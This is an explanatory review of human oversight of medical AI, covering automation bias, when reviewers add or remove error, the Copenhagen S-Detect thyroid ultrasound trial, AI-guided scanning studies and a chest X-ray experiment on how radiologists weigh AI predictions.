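# Human-in-the-loop oversight of medical AI: whether clinicians and operators reduce or add error, and what their review costs

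## What a human in the loop is supposed to do, and how to tell whether it works

Human oversight of medical AI means that a person operates the software, checks its output or makes the final decision about the patient. Some of this software reads scans, some estimates risk in emergency departments, and some drafts clinical text. For all of these uses, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization advise clinicians to review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon's *Clinician in the loop* (2026). This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, a term borrowed from engineering, and it means that a person must act on each AI output before it takes effect.

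Toro-Tobon describes a routine case. An endocrinologist scans a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If the clinician accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary care that could harm her. An override, meaning any human decision that departs from the AI's output, requires the clinician to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy. If the tool is right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the clinician may be liable for the delay.

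By some estimates up to 67% of people have thyroid nodules, and the vast majority of nodules are benign, according to *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025). A clinician who judges a nodule benign will therefore usually be right, but that base rate doesn't help her identify the rare patient with a malignant nodule, whom the tool is meant to find. Toro-Tobon concludes that patients cannot rely on the clinician as a failsafe. Checking whether that is true in a given clinic partly means counting how many of the tool's errors the clinician catches and how many of its correct outputs she rejects.

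### Where the person stands

The operator is the person who uses the AI tool on a patient or case, by making its input or judging its output. Making the input, such as an image or recording, is called acquisition. In ultrasound, acquisition is skilled manual work done before the software analyses anything.

More often the discussion is about clinicians who decide with advice. They may see the AI's output before they form a view (AI-first) or only after they have committed to one (AI-second). The order matters to patients, and it matters to researchers because AI-second lets them see whether the output changed the decision. Such changes can be beneficial (wrong to right) or harmful (right to wrong). Even then, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance from cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*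 (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) adds that people may cling to their initial guess in AI-second, and that much real work includes no independent human decision before the AI's output arrives.

A person can also act as a second reader, judging each case independently of the AI, with a rule for settling disagreements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a scheme in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI differ. Across ten datasets, when the AI was right, this scheme reached the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's output as advice. People seldom changed their minds when they disagreed with a correct AI output, but a new person breaking the tie tended to side with it. The scheme was somewhat less accurate than advice when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses.

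In the simplest form of human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve each AI output before it is acted on. With a human on the loop, the AI acts and a person monitors it, reviewing only samples or flagged cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and looks only at aggregate performance. Some tools also abstain, returning no result when the input is poor or uncertainty is high, and a person must then handle the case.

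These positions can coexist in one hospital. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for a single patient, a system designer who watches many cases for drift in the model's performance, and a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. The radiologist can protect the current patient but may miss a slow decline that is obvious to the designer, who can protect only later patients.

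Clinicians also shape these tools before release. At the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, they contribute at every stage of development, from wording prompts to validating models, as *Clinical AI in Radiology* (Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues, 2026) explains. That work can improve a tool, but it can't catch the wrong outputs the tool produces later, with new patients and operators. Someone has to review outputs, correct them and supply missing context during use, which is how *AIDCare*, a prototype for diabetes care, describes the clinician's role. If those corrections don't reach the people who maintain the model, the next clinician will see the same error.

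### Accepting too much, and accepting too little

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when independent judgment would have been right. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides it into errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. A reviewer who reads only flagged scans is especially at risk of errors of omission.

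Wrong advice from an AI can make clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, after seeing a category supposedly suggested by an AI product. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to purported AI advice, not error rates in a working clinic.

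Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting a machine's output even though the machine is more accurate than one's own judgment. The definition depends on what the person could have expected, not on how the single case came out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes this distinction for reliance in general. Reliance can be judged by outcome, in which case accepting a wrong output always counts against the person, or by strategy, in which case accepting is appropriate whenever the AI was expected to do better than the human. By the second standard, a junior doctor who defers to a more accurate tool has done nothing wrong, even if the tool turns out to be wrong in that case. But if she always defers because of the tool's record, the pair can never do better than the tool.

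*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives a sensible rule for a single case when workers sort items into categories. A worker should switch to the AI's answer when the probability that her own is right is below the AI's accuracy, and otherwise keep her own. She will depart from this rule if an evaluator can see how much she relies on the AI and she is penalized or rewarded for it. A penalty will lead her to keep some answers she should drop, and a reward will lead her to drop some she should keep. The paperwork in the thyroid case plausibly rewards agreement, since only an override requires a written defence.

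### Two standards of success

To judge an arrangement one needs two baselines. AI alone is the accuracy of the system when its output stands without human change. The unassisted clinician is the accuracy of the same clinicians when they see no AI output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, propose that oversight may count as successful if the pair exceeds AI alone, or if the pair does not fall below the unassisted clinician. Beating both baselines is complementarity. (Schoeffer and colleagues use that word more loosely, for any pair that beats AI alone.)

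An arrangement can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose unassisted clinicians are right in 85% of cases, AI alone in 95%, and the pair in 91%. Patients are better off than before the hospital bought the tool, but worse off than if nobody had changed its outputs. The reverse happened in Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment, in which physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds with an AI that the researchers made progressively less reliable. Once its accuracy had fallen to 60% or below, the pairs beat AI alone because people caught some of its errors, but they did worse than people had done before seeing the AI's output. An evaluator who compared the pairs only with AI alone would have concluded that the oversight worked.

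The right baseline for judging a clinician working with AI depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. It is the unassisted clinician if the hospital would use no AI, and the AI alone if the hospital would let the software run by itself. Many evaluations measure only one of these baselines.

### The accounting

For a yes-or-no task the comparison with AI alone comes down to three quantities. Let *a* be the accuracy of AI alone. Let *f* be the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its wrong outputs that the person corrects. The pair is right when the AI was right and the person left it so, or when the AI was wrong and the person put it right:

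$$\text{joint accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

Subtract *a*, and what remains is the human's contribution, (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*: errors corrected minus correct outputs spoiled. It is positive only if

$$f < \frac{c(1-a)}{a}$$

Take a reviewer who corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides one correct output in twenty, so that *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.05. Over 1,000 cases:

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Joint accuracy |
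|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 0.860 |
| 0.90 | 50 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.905 |
| 0.98 | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.941 |

When the AI's accuracy is 0.90, the reviewer raises it by half a percentage point, but at 0.98 the same reviewer lowers it by almost four. Review starts to reduce accuracy once the AI's own accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *f*), about 0.91 here, where *c* is the share of AI errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. At 0.98, a reviewer who caught every AI error but still overrode 5% of the correct outputs would bring the combined accuracy down to 0.951. To break even, that reviewer would have to keep wrong overrides to about 2%.

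The reviewer has to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones. Schoeffer and colleagues, whose accounting the formula restates, prove that a person who cannot do so will on average never improve on an AI that is better than chance. They also show that the number of overrides is a poor measure of whether review helps. If a tool is right in seven cases out of ten and a person overrides three of its outputs, joint accuracy is 100% when all three overrides correct errors, but 40% when all three replace correct outputs.

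Joint accuracy alone is not much more informative. The same gain can come from accepting more of the correct outputs or from getting better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026). This matters in practice because the explanations developers attach to AI outputs tend to raise acceptance without improving people's ability to tell the two apart. Evaluations should therefore report *f* and *c* separately.

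Few realistic values are available, and those are rough. *EduPanel* (2026) is a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, a field far from medicine, but its experts did face planted errors. They registered disagreement with 44% of those errors and with 10% of the correct outputs. If every disagreement had become an override, such reviewers would have helped only if the tool was less than about 81% accurate. In practice, the experts often recognised a bad output but left their own rating unchanged. Schlicker and colleagues' experiment ended with a block in which the AI was always wrong, so *a* was zero and joint accuracy equalled *c*, which was 58%.

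*c* also changes as developers improve the tool. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that highly accurate automation makes automation bias more common, so clinicians become less able to spot the remaining failures. Greater trust may also lower *f*, which would improve the reviewer's results. Abstention has a related weakness because it gives people the cases in which the AI has the least confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a non-medical experiment in which people saw a model's two best answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance, on the majority it got wrong.

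### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is not equivalent to a needless biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases correctly flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. If 50 nodules in 1,000 are malignant, a tool that labels every nodule benign is 95% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. One remedy is to apply the formula separately to diseased and healthy patients, replacing *a* with sensitivity for the first group and specificity for the second, and using each group's own *f* and *c*. This may change the verdict on whether review helps. Suppose that in the bottom row of the table, the ten corrected errors were all missed cancers, and the 49 spoiled outputs all came from healthy people whom the reviewer sent for a further test. Review lowered accuracy, but many clinicians would still accept about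 five extra tests for each cancer found.

Accuracy figures also leave out the time that review takes. The reviewer looks at 20 cases for each error corrected when the AI's accuracy is 0.90, and at 100 when it is 0.98. If each review takes two minutes, the time per correction rises from 40 minutes to more than three hours, which is time taken from the care of other patients.

The values of *f* and *c* are also averages over reviewers who may differ widely. Suppose two reviewers each correct half of the errors, but one wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs and the other 8%. Their average rates match those of the reviewer in the table. With a tool that is 90% accurate, the first reaches an accuracy of 0.932 and the second 0.878. A hospital that knows only the average of 0.905 will conclude that review helps, even though the second reviewer's patients would, on average, have done better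 with AI alone.

Finally, when the operator also produces the input, *a* depends on the operator as well as the software, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the software. Edström and colleagues found that one thyroid tool's accuracy on the same patients varied widely with who held the probe. If an evaluator compares the operator and AI as a pair against "AI alone", the baseline already includes the operator's work.

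## Thyroid ultrasound: the operator changes what the AI sees

S-Detect, a thyroid tool that Samsung Medison installs on its ultrasound machines, varied in accuracy depending on who held the probe. Edström and colleagues tested it at Rigshospitalet, a university hospital in Copenhagen. In Denmark, ear, nose and throat surgeons do their own neck scans instead of sending patients to radiology, so one person makes the image, reads it and decides whether to order a biopsy.

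### The Copenhagen trial

The twenty operators were eight final-year medical students, three first-year registrars (doctors in specialist training) and nine senior registrars with formal ultrasound training. The students had two hours of teaching on thyroid ultrasound, and everyone had half an hour on S-Detect. The researchers set up five stations, each with one machine and one patient with a thyroid nodule, and gave every operator ten minutes at each. Two experts rated the operators' scanning from 1 to 5. The students averaged 2.6, the first-year registrars 2.7 and the seniors 4.3.

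In this AI-second design, the operator at each station first measured the nodule and graded it on EU-TIRADS, a European scale of suspicion from 2 (benign) to 5 (high risk). The operator then froze one image, ran S-Detect on it, read the result ("Possibly benign" or "Possibly malignant") and graded the nodule again. The researchers derived a biopsy recommendation from each grade and the nodule's size. Grade 3 nodules qualified for biopsy above 20 mm, grade 4 above 15 mm and grade 5 above 10 mm, while grade 2 nodules never qualified. The researchers counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the consensus of three experts who had scanned the same patients.

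The operators' recommendations were right 69.8% of the time on average before they saw S-Detect's output and 69.3% afterwards. Of 90 usable recommendations, 11 changed, four from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. If the output were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than half the time. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that S-Detect did harm, and it shows no sign of benefit.

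A net loss of three correct recommendations in 90 is a fall of 3.3 percentage points, but the averages fell by only 0.5 points. Part of the reason is that the researchers seem to have averaged over operators rather than cases. Weighting the three group means by group size reproduces both totals. Ten cases had no usable recommendation, so some operators' scores rest on fewer than five patients, and each of those patients counts for more in the average.

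The averages before and after also seem to be based on different sets of patients. The senior registrars' scores ranged from 60% to 80% before they saw the AI's output and from 33% to 100% afterwards, yet they changed only one recommendation. A single change can't move both ends of the range, so at least one senior registrar's score must have shifted because cases dropped out. The count of four against seven is a better guide because it compares each recommendation with its own earlier version.

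Neither figure is a good measure of the operators' skill, because the experts wanted a biopsy for four of the five patients. An operator who recommended a biopsy for every patient without looking would have scored 80%.

### When a correct output leads to a wrong decision

S-Detect estimated whether a nodule was benign, while the operators recommended whether to biopsy it. The researchers checked S-Detect's result against laboratory findings on cells or tissue, which showed that four of the five nodules were benign. But the experts thought three of those four still needed a biopsy, because their size and appearance made cancer possible. An operator who trusted a correct "Possibly benign" result and lowered the grade could therefore make a wrong recommendation.

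*The human variable* (Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on the trial, divides the seven harmful changes into four biopsies that operators wrongly dropped and three that they wrongly added. Only one patient in the trial did not need a biopsy, a woman with a fluid-filled cyst, so all three added biopsies must have been hers. Oddly, S-Detect had classified her cyst as benign every time, so something else on the screen presumably changed the operators' minds. S-Detect also displays measurements and its own EU-TIRADS description, and because the cyst was 31 mm long, moving it from grade 2 to grade 3 was enough to trigger a biopsy.

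The researchers could not derive a biopsy recommendation from S-Detect alone, because it doesn't distinguish mildly dark nodules from markedly dark ones, and that difference separates grade 4 from grade 5. The trial therefore has no AI-alone baseline for whether to biopsy, the decision that matters to the patient, and this limits what it can show about oversight.

### From the neck to the frozen image

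S-Detect's own classifications were right in 71.3% of cases on average, ranging from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The senior registrars alone covered that full range. S-Detect was right on every scan of the cyst and of a follicular adenoma (a benign tumour), on 90% of the scans of one benign goitre, and on 55% of the scans of the other. It was right on 15% of the scans of the only cancer.

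That last patient is the clearest evidence that the operator affects the software's result. Twenty people scanned the same nodule on the same machine, and the software classified it as benign for about half of them and malignant for the rest. The difference must come from what the operators did between putting the probe on her neck and pressing the analysis button.

An ultrasound image is a flat slice through a solid object, and the angle of the probe determines which slice. One slice may pass through specks of calcium or a ragged edge, both of which raise suspicion, while another a few millimetres away misses them. An oblique slice also changes the nodule's apparent proportions, and a nodule that is taller (front to back) than it is wide (side to side) counts as high risk.

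The operator also sets the depth of the image. If it extends too far into the neck, the nodule takes up a small part of the image and its edge spans fewer pixels. If it is too shallow, the far side of the nodule may be cut off. Detail also blurs outside the beam's focus.

Pressing the probe harder squeezes soft tissue from front to back, which can make a nodule look flatter. The woman whose results split almost evenly had a nodule 17 mm high and 14 mm wide. Being taller than it was wide was one of the features that made it suspicious, and a distortion of a few millimetres could remove that feature. Nobody has shown that this happened, but across all patients S-Detect's width measurements differed from the experts' by an average of 2.4 mm, compared with 1.7 mm for the operators' own measurements.

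Then the operator, who has watched moving images for several minutes, chooses one still frame for the software. She also marks the region that contains the nodule, and either she or S-Detect outlines the nodule. The software uses that outline to measure the nodule and describe its margin. Research on the breast version of S-Detect, cited by Edström and colleagues, suggests how much the choice of slice can matter. When operators imaged the same lesion in two planes, the two diagnoses disagreed in 11.6% to 18.1% of cases.

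An error made at this stage is hard to correct later. Someone who reviews the saved frame can notice that the software misread it, but can't see a part of the nodule that the frame leaves out. The operator can see that part while the patient is still on the couch.

S-Detect tends to look better in studies that start from stored images, which don't expose this problem. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of S-Detect in distinguishing benign and malignant thyroid nodules* covered 2,713 nodules and found a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.74. In *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked back at 115 nodules that junior sonographers had assessed and found that S-Detect was 89.6% accurate and the juniors 77.4%. Edström and colleagues point out that in much of the earlier research, experienced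 operators made the scans and picked the best image for analysis. They think this may be why their own novices gained nothing. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the earlier studies also tested an easier task, telling benign nodules from malignant ones rather than deciding whether to do a biopsy.

### Did poor images hold the novices back?

In Athreya and colleagues' account, S-Detect didn't help experts because they rarely changed their minds, and it didn't help novices because they gave the AI worse images. The claim about experienced operators fits the data. Nine senior registrars made one of the 11 changes, while eight students made seven and the three first-year registrars made three.

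The claim about the novices does not fit well. If poor scanning had degraded S-Detect's output, its accuracy should have risen with the operators' skill:

| Group | Scanning skill (1–5) | S-Detect's accuracy | Biopsy recommendations correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (8) | 2.6 | 74.4% | 74.4% → 67.1% |
| First-year registrars (3) | 2.7 | 60.0% | 60.0% → 71.7% |
| Senior registrars (9) | 4.3 | 72.2% | 68.9% → 70.4% |

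S-Detect did about as well on the students' images as on the seniors', and worse on those taken by the three first-year registrars. But the registrars' recommendations improved the most, and the students' were the only ones to get worse, even though S-Detect did best on the students' images. None of these differences was statistically significant. Elsewhere in the commentary, which had no external peer review, Athreya and colleagues write that image quality did not selectively disadvantage novices and that the small number of patients is the most likely reason for the null result.

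Skill may still matter. The experts rated overall scanning technique, not the frames that went into S-Detect, and they did so at only two of the five stations. S-Detect nearly always failed at the station with the cancer and never failed at the one with the adenoma, so a better frame had little chance of improving the result at the first and none at the second.

The range of 40% to 100% needs similar care. With five patients each, an operator's score moves in steps of 20 points, and luck alone produces a wide spread. Suppose that S-Detect's chance of being right depended only on the patient and was the same for every operator. Using the success rates above, the chance of getting all five right is

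$$0.15 \times 0.90 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.55 \approx 0.07$$

and the chance of getting only the cyst and the adenoma right is 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.45, or about 0.04. Among 20 such operators one would expect one or two to score 100% and about one to score 40%. So the observed range is compatible with there being no consistently good or bad operators at all. S-Detect's output clearly varied from scan to scan. Whether some people reliably produce better inputs than others is a separate question, and the trial can't answer it because nobody scanned the same patient twice.

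The answer matters because a hospital can find and train operators who are reliably worse, but training a few people will do little if everyone produces a misleading frame now and then. In that case, the operator needs a warning at the moment it happens. A follow-up trial could distinguish between these possibilities by having each operator scan each patient several times and keeping every frame. Running S-Detect on all the frames with outlines drawn by one expert would then show how much of the variation came from the slice and how much from the outline.

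The study had only five volunteers and one cancer, a limit that better analysis could not remove. S-Detect's 15% therefore estimates its performance on one woman's tumour, not its sensitivity in general. Laboratory examination of removed tissue confirmed only one of the benign diagnoses, and the other three rest on cells drawn through a needle, which is less certain. The operators also re-graded each nodule immediately after grading it themselves, so they may have kept to their first answer, which is a risk whenever the AI's result comes second.

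### Feedback while the patient is still there

As the Copenhagen operators used it, S-Detect produced one of two results for any frame they submitted, and neither result indicated that a frame was unsuitable. Developers of other ultrasound software have tried to address this problem by giving operators feedback during the scan.

The lung software tested in *Artificial intelligence–guided lung ultrasound by nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025), for example, takes the operator through eight zones of the chest. For each zone, it shows roughly where to put the probe and what a good image looks like. As the operator scans, it labels the structures in view, such as the lining of the lung and the shadows of the ribs, and a meter shows how close the image is to diagnostic quality. When the meter passes a threshold, the software automatically records a clip of four to six seconds.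 If a minute goes by without an adequate image, the operator may save the best clip so far and move on.

Heart ultrasound software can also give the operator instructions for moving the probe. The heart's complicated three-dimensional shape is much the same in everyone, so a model can recognise the view on the screen and infer the probe's position. The lung offers fewer such clues, so the developers of lung software relied on landmarks and a meter. Guiding the probe for a thyroid nodule is probably harder still. Software could recognise a cross-section of the thyroid and judge whether the image is sharp, but nodules have no standard view to steer towards, and the slice that reveals a cancer differs from patient to patient.

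A high quality score can therefore mislead, because a frame may be sharp and well centred but taken through the wrong part of the nodule. A whole examination can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance in bedside ultrasound, recommends that lung software enforce coverage of every zone so that a few good clips don't give false reassurance. The quality check itself can also be wrong. In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices in Performing Focused Assessment*, which concerns abdominal scans after injury, the model behind the live feedback sorted acceptable images from unacceptable ones with an accuracy of 0.941, which means it misjudged about six images in a hundred.

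When images stay poor, Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, want the software to abstain and the clinic to have a route to expert review. Athreya and colleagues suggest an intermediate step, in which the software flags an uncertain result that seems to come from a bad scan and prompts the operator to scan again. Rescanning during the examination takes about a minute, but if the problem is found after the patient has gone home, she needs another appointment, as happens with unusable retinal photographs in diabetic eye screening.

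### What developers can fix beforehand

Humans also give feedback earlier, while developers are building the model. For the lung software, sonographers and physicians outlined structures in about 20,000 frames from roughly 1,000 patients. The model learned to find those structures, and the quality meter is calculated from its output, so the experts' labels indirectly guide the nurse who watches the meter. Developers can make labelling more efficient through active learning, in which experts first label the images where the model's predictions are least certain.

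They can also train on imperfect scans, which Athreya and colleagues recommend for the thyroid. An experiment that Li and Wang describe, on microscope images of thyroid cells, suggests how much this can help. A model read the same 100 slides from images made by a laboratory scanner and by a smartphone. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.978 with the scanner and 0.895 with the phone. After the researchers varied the colours in the training images, the phone's AUC rose to 0.960, recovering most of the loss.

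But the phone pictures still contained the cells, and a model can learn to tolerate inaccurate colours. Training on poor scans can't teach a model to find calcium specks in a slice that doesn't pass through them. The operator has to move the probe, so the feedback has to arrive during the scan. Corrections that clinicians make while using the system may later serve as training data, but they come too late for the patient whose nodule was badly imaged.

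Some developers are trying to make the choice of frame matter less. Li and Wang describe a model that analyses several images from one examination together, and Athreya and colleagues want models that work from the ultrasound video. Either approach would reduce the effect of one bad frame, though the operator would still have to sweep the probe across the right tissue.

### Can guidance replace scanning skill?

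Most trials of guided scanning concern the heart. The best known is by Narang and colleagues (2021), who had eight nurses without echocardiography experience scan 240 patients using Caption Health's software. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, the nurses' images were good enough to assess the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients and the right ventricle in 92.5%. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026) covers the same trial but gives figures of around 96% for the left ventricle.

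Wright and colleagues also summarise several later studies, including Mears and colleagues (2024) in a neurological intensive care unit and Huang and colleagues (2024) in patients with suspected heart failure. Wright and colleagues' own study used Caption Health's software in two rural towns and four remote communities in Australia. The table lists these studies alongside the lung trial.

| Trial | Operators and training | Patients or scans | Outcome measured | Result |
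|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narang, heart | 8 nurses; 1 hour of teaching, 9 practice scans | 240 patients | Image quality | Left ventricle assessable in 98.8% |
| Mears, heart | 42 staff, median 2 scans each; 10-minute introduction | 184 scans | Image quality | 28% to 53% interpretable, depending on the view |
| Huang, heart | 1 study coordinator; 2 weeks | 100 patients | Diagnosis of weak pumping | AUC 0.88 |
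| Baloescu, lung | 21 staff; for non-physicians, 2.5 hours of supervised practice | 176 patients | Image quality | 98.3% of diagnostic quality |
| Wright, heart | 10 staff; 2 half-days plus online material | 181 patients | Image quality | 45% with adequate images from both main positions |

Only Huang and colleagues' result in the table concerns a diagnosis. The other results show that an expert could have read the images, which is necessary for a correct diagnosis but doesn't guarantee one. However, one person did all the scanning in Huang's trial, so we can't use it to compare operators. That person's improvement levelled off somewhere between the 40th and the 60th scan, which suggests how long learning takes.

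The lung trial produced the most impressive result on image quality. Each patient had one scan by a staff member using the software and one by a lung ultrasound expert without it. Five experts judged the images without knowing which kind of operator had made them, and Baloescu and colleagues found no significant difference in quality. The word "nonexperts" in the title is slightly too broad, since four of the 21 operators were physicians with previous lung ultrasound experience, and they made 38 of the scans. This hardly affects the result, because only three of the 176 examinations fell short on quality. Even if the other 17 operators made all three, they succeeded in 135 of their 138 examinations.

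The trial had no group of nurses and assistants who received the same training but scanned without the software's guidance, so some of the success may be due to the hours of practice. The researchers also acknowledge that, after that practice, their operators may not resemble the average novice.

The Australian result is much less encouraging, though it isn't directly comparable with Narang's. Narang and colleagues asked whether experts could assess a given part of the heart from the examination as a whole. Wright and colleagues had a sonographer score each view and counted a scan as complete only if at least half the images were adequate from both positions, beside the breastbone and at the tip of the heart. Operators met this standard beside the breastbone in 72% of patients but at the tip of the heart in only 55%. Wright and colleagues suspect that scanning was harder to learn outside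 a cardiology department, with no sonographer nearby to ask.

The study also reports that practice and medical training helped. The odds of a complete scan were almost three times as high from an operator's 11th scan onwards, and nearly four times as high when a physician held the probe. But two physicians made 110 of the 181 scans, so the effects of experience and profession were almost impossible to separate. Neither effect remained once the analysis allowed for differences between individual operators. The odds ratio for physicians became 0.47, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 2.21, which is compatible with physicians having much lower odds of a complete scan or about twice the odds. A learning curve seems likely, but the study is too small to establish one.

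The patient's body had a more robust effect, as larger patients and those with high blood pressure were still less likely to have a complete scan after the adjustment. If software does not analyse poor images, those patients will more often leave without a result, and someone will have to arrange another scan. Wright and colleagues conclude that guided scanning at this level suits occasional use where no sonographer is available, and that patients with signs of a weak heart or valve disease should then have a full examination.

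## Chest X-rays and echocardiograms: why readers given the same AI result differ

The Copenhagen operators each made their own images, so S-Detect gave them different results for the same patient. Radiologists who read a stored chest X-ray all see the same image and, if they have an AI tool, the same output. Any differences between them must come from how they read the image and what they do with the output.

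### One X-ray, one prediction, 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working paper first circulated in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 academic model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding, using only the image.

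The radiologists worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with CheXpert's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and all three. For each finding, they moved a slider to the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most, 159, saw each patient only once. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

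Few chest findings have a definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer and measured accuracy as agreement with it. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a patch of lung that looks white because something other than air fills it) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

CheXpert alone had an AUC of 0.85, which put it ahead of 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own probabilities 18.3% closer to the model's, but on average their assessments came no closer to the panel's. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the distance from the panel by 4%. Radiologists spent 2.8 minutes on the average patient, and about 4% longer when they had the AI predictions.

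Agarwal and colleagues found that the average concealed both gains and losses. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw a CheXpert prediction that put the probability of a finding close to zero. Middling predictions made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure about a case and harmed the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was there. Very few X-rays had a prediction above 80%, so the experiment can't show much about how high predictions affect radiologists.

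The losses are surprising because a person who weighs evidence correctly can give a vague prediction little or no weight, so on average it should never make her readings worse. These radiologists must have combined the evidence badly.

### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. Multiplying the odds by this number, the likelihood ratio, gives 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI then returns a result that is nine times as common in patients with the disease. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, she could multiply by nine and get 36 to 9, or 80%.

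But the AI may be reacting to the same shadow. Suppose the shadow and the AI's result together are therefore only 12 times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The odds of disease are then 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. For a reader who has already taken the shadow into account, the AI's result should only triple the odds. By raising them further, she has counted some of the same evidence twice.

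Treating overlapping evidence as independent is one of the two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues identify. The other is giving the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. It is milder than outright rejection, because the reader still moves towards the AI, only not far enough. Their model of a radiologist's final odds contains both:

$$\text{final odds} = (\text{AI's likelihood ratio})^{\,b} \times (\text{own odds})^{\,d}$$

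A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the AI's ratio given what she has already seen, which is three in the example. The radiologists behaved as if they used the AI's ratio on its own, which is nine, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. In the example, this gives:

| How she combines the evidence | Probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Her own reading only | 31% |
| Full weight to the AI, overlap ignored | 80% |
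| Full weight to the AI, overlap taken into account | 57% |
| The weights estimated in the experiment, overlap ignored | 46% |

The mistakes here have opposite effects, and underweighting has the larger one. The resulting error may not matter much for the patient. The median radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up whenever the probability exceeds 33%. Her estimate of 46% is above that threshold, so she correctly recommends follow-up, which she would not have done alone.

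Underweighting by itself can waste good advice, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that it can't make a decision worse, because the reader moves in the right direction and stops short. Ignoring overlap can send her in the wrong direction. In another example, a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 30% because of a shadow. The AI usually gives about 50% for shadows like this one, but this time it gives 20%. That should reassure her, since the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than usual. But if she compares 20% with the 10% of all patients who have the disease, the result seems to be a reason for more concern. With the experiment's weights, her estimate rises to 37%, and she orders follow-up that neither her own reading nor a correct use of the AI would have justified.

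This seems to have happened with the middling predictions. When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their estimates on average, while a correct combination would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by how ignoring overlap should affect them, and measured the change in the gap between the reader's probability and the panel's verdict (scored 0 or 1). In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring overlap should push the reader the wrong way, and the gap grew by 0.042. In 52.4%, it should push the reader the right way but perhaps too far, and the gap grew by 0.032. In the other 25.1%, it should push the reader the right way without overshooting, and the gap shrank by 0.095. Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to almost exactly zero, which is the average result.

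The researchers inferred these mistakes from the radiologists' answers, assuming that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture what she saw in the image. They ruled out another explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to revise their probabilities upwards but not downwards, because the radiologists did revise downwards when CheXpert's probability was near zero.

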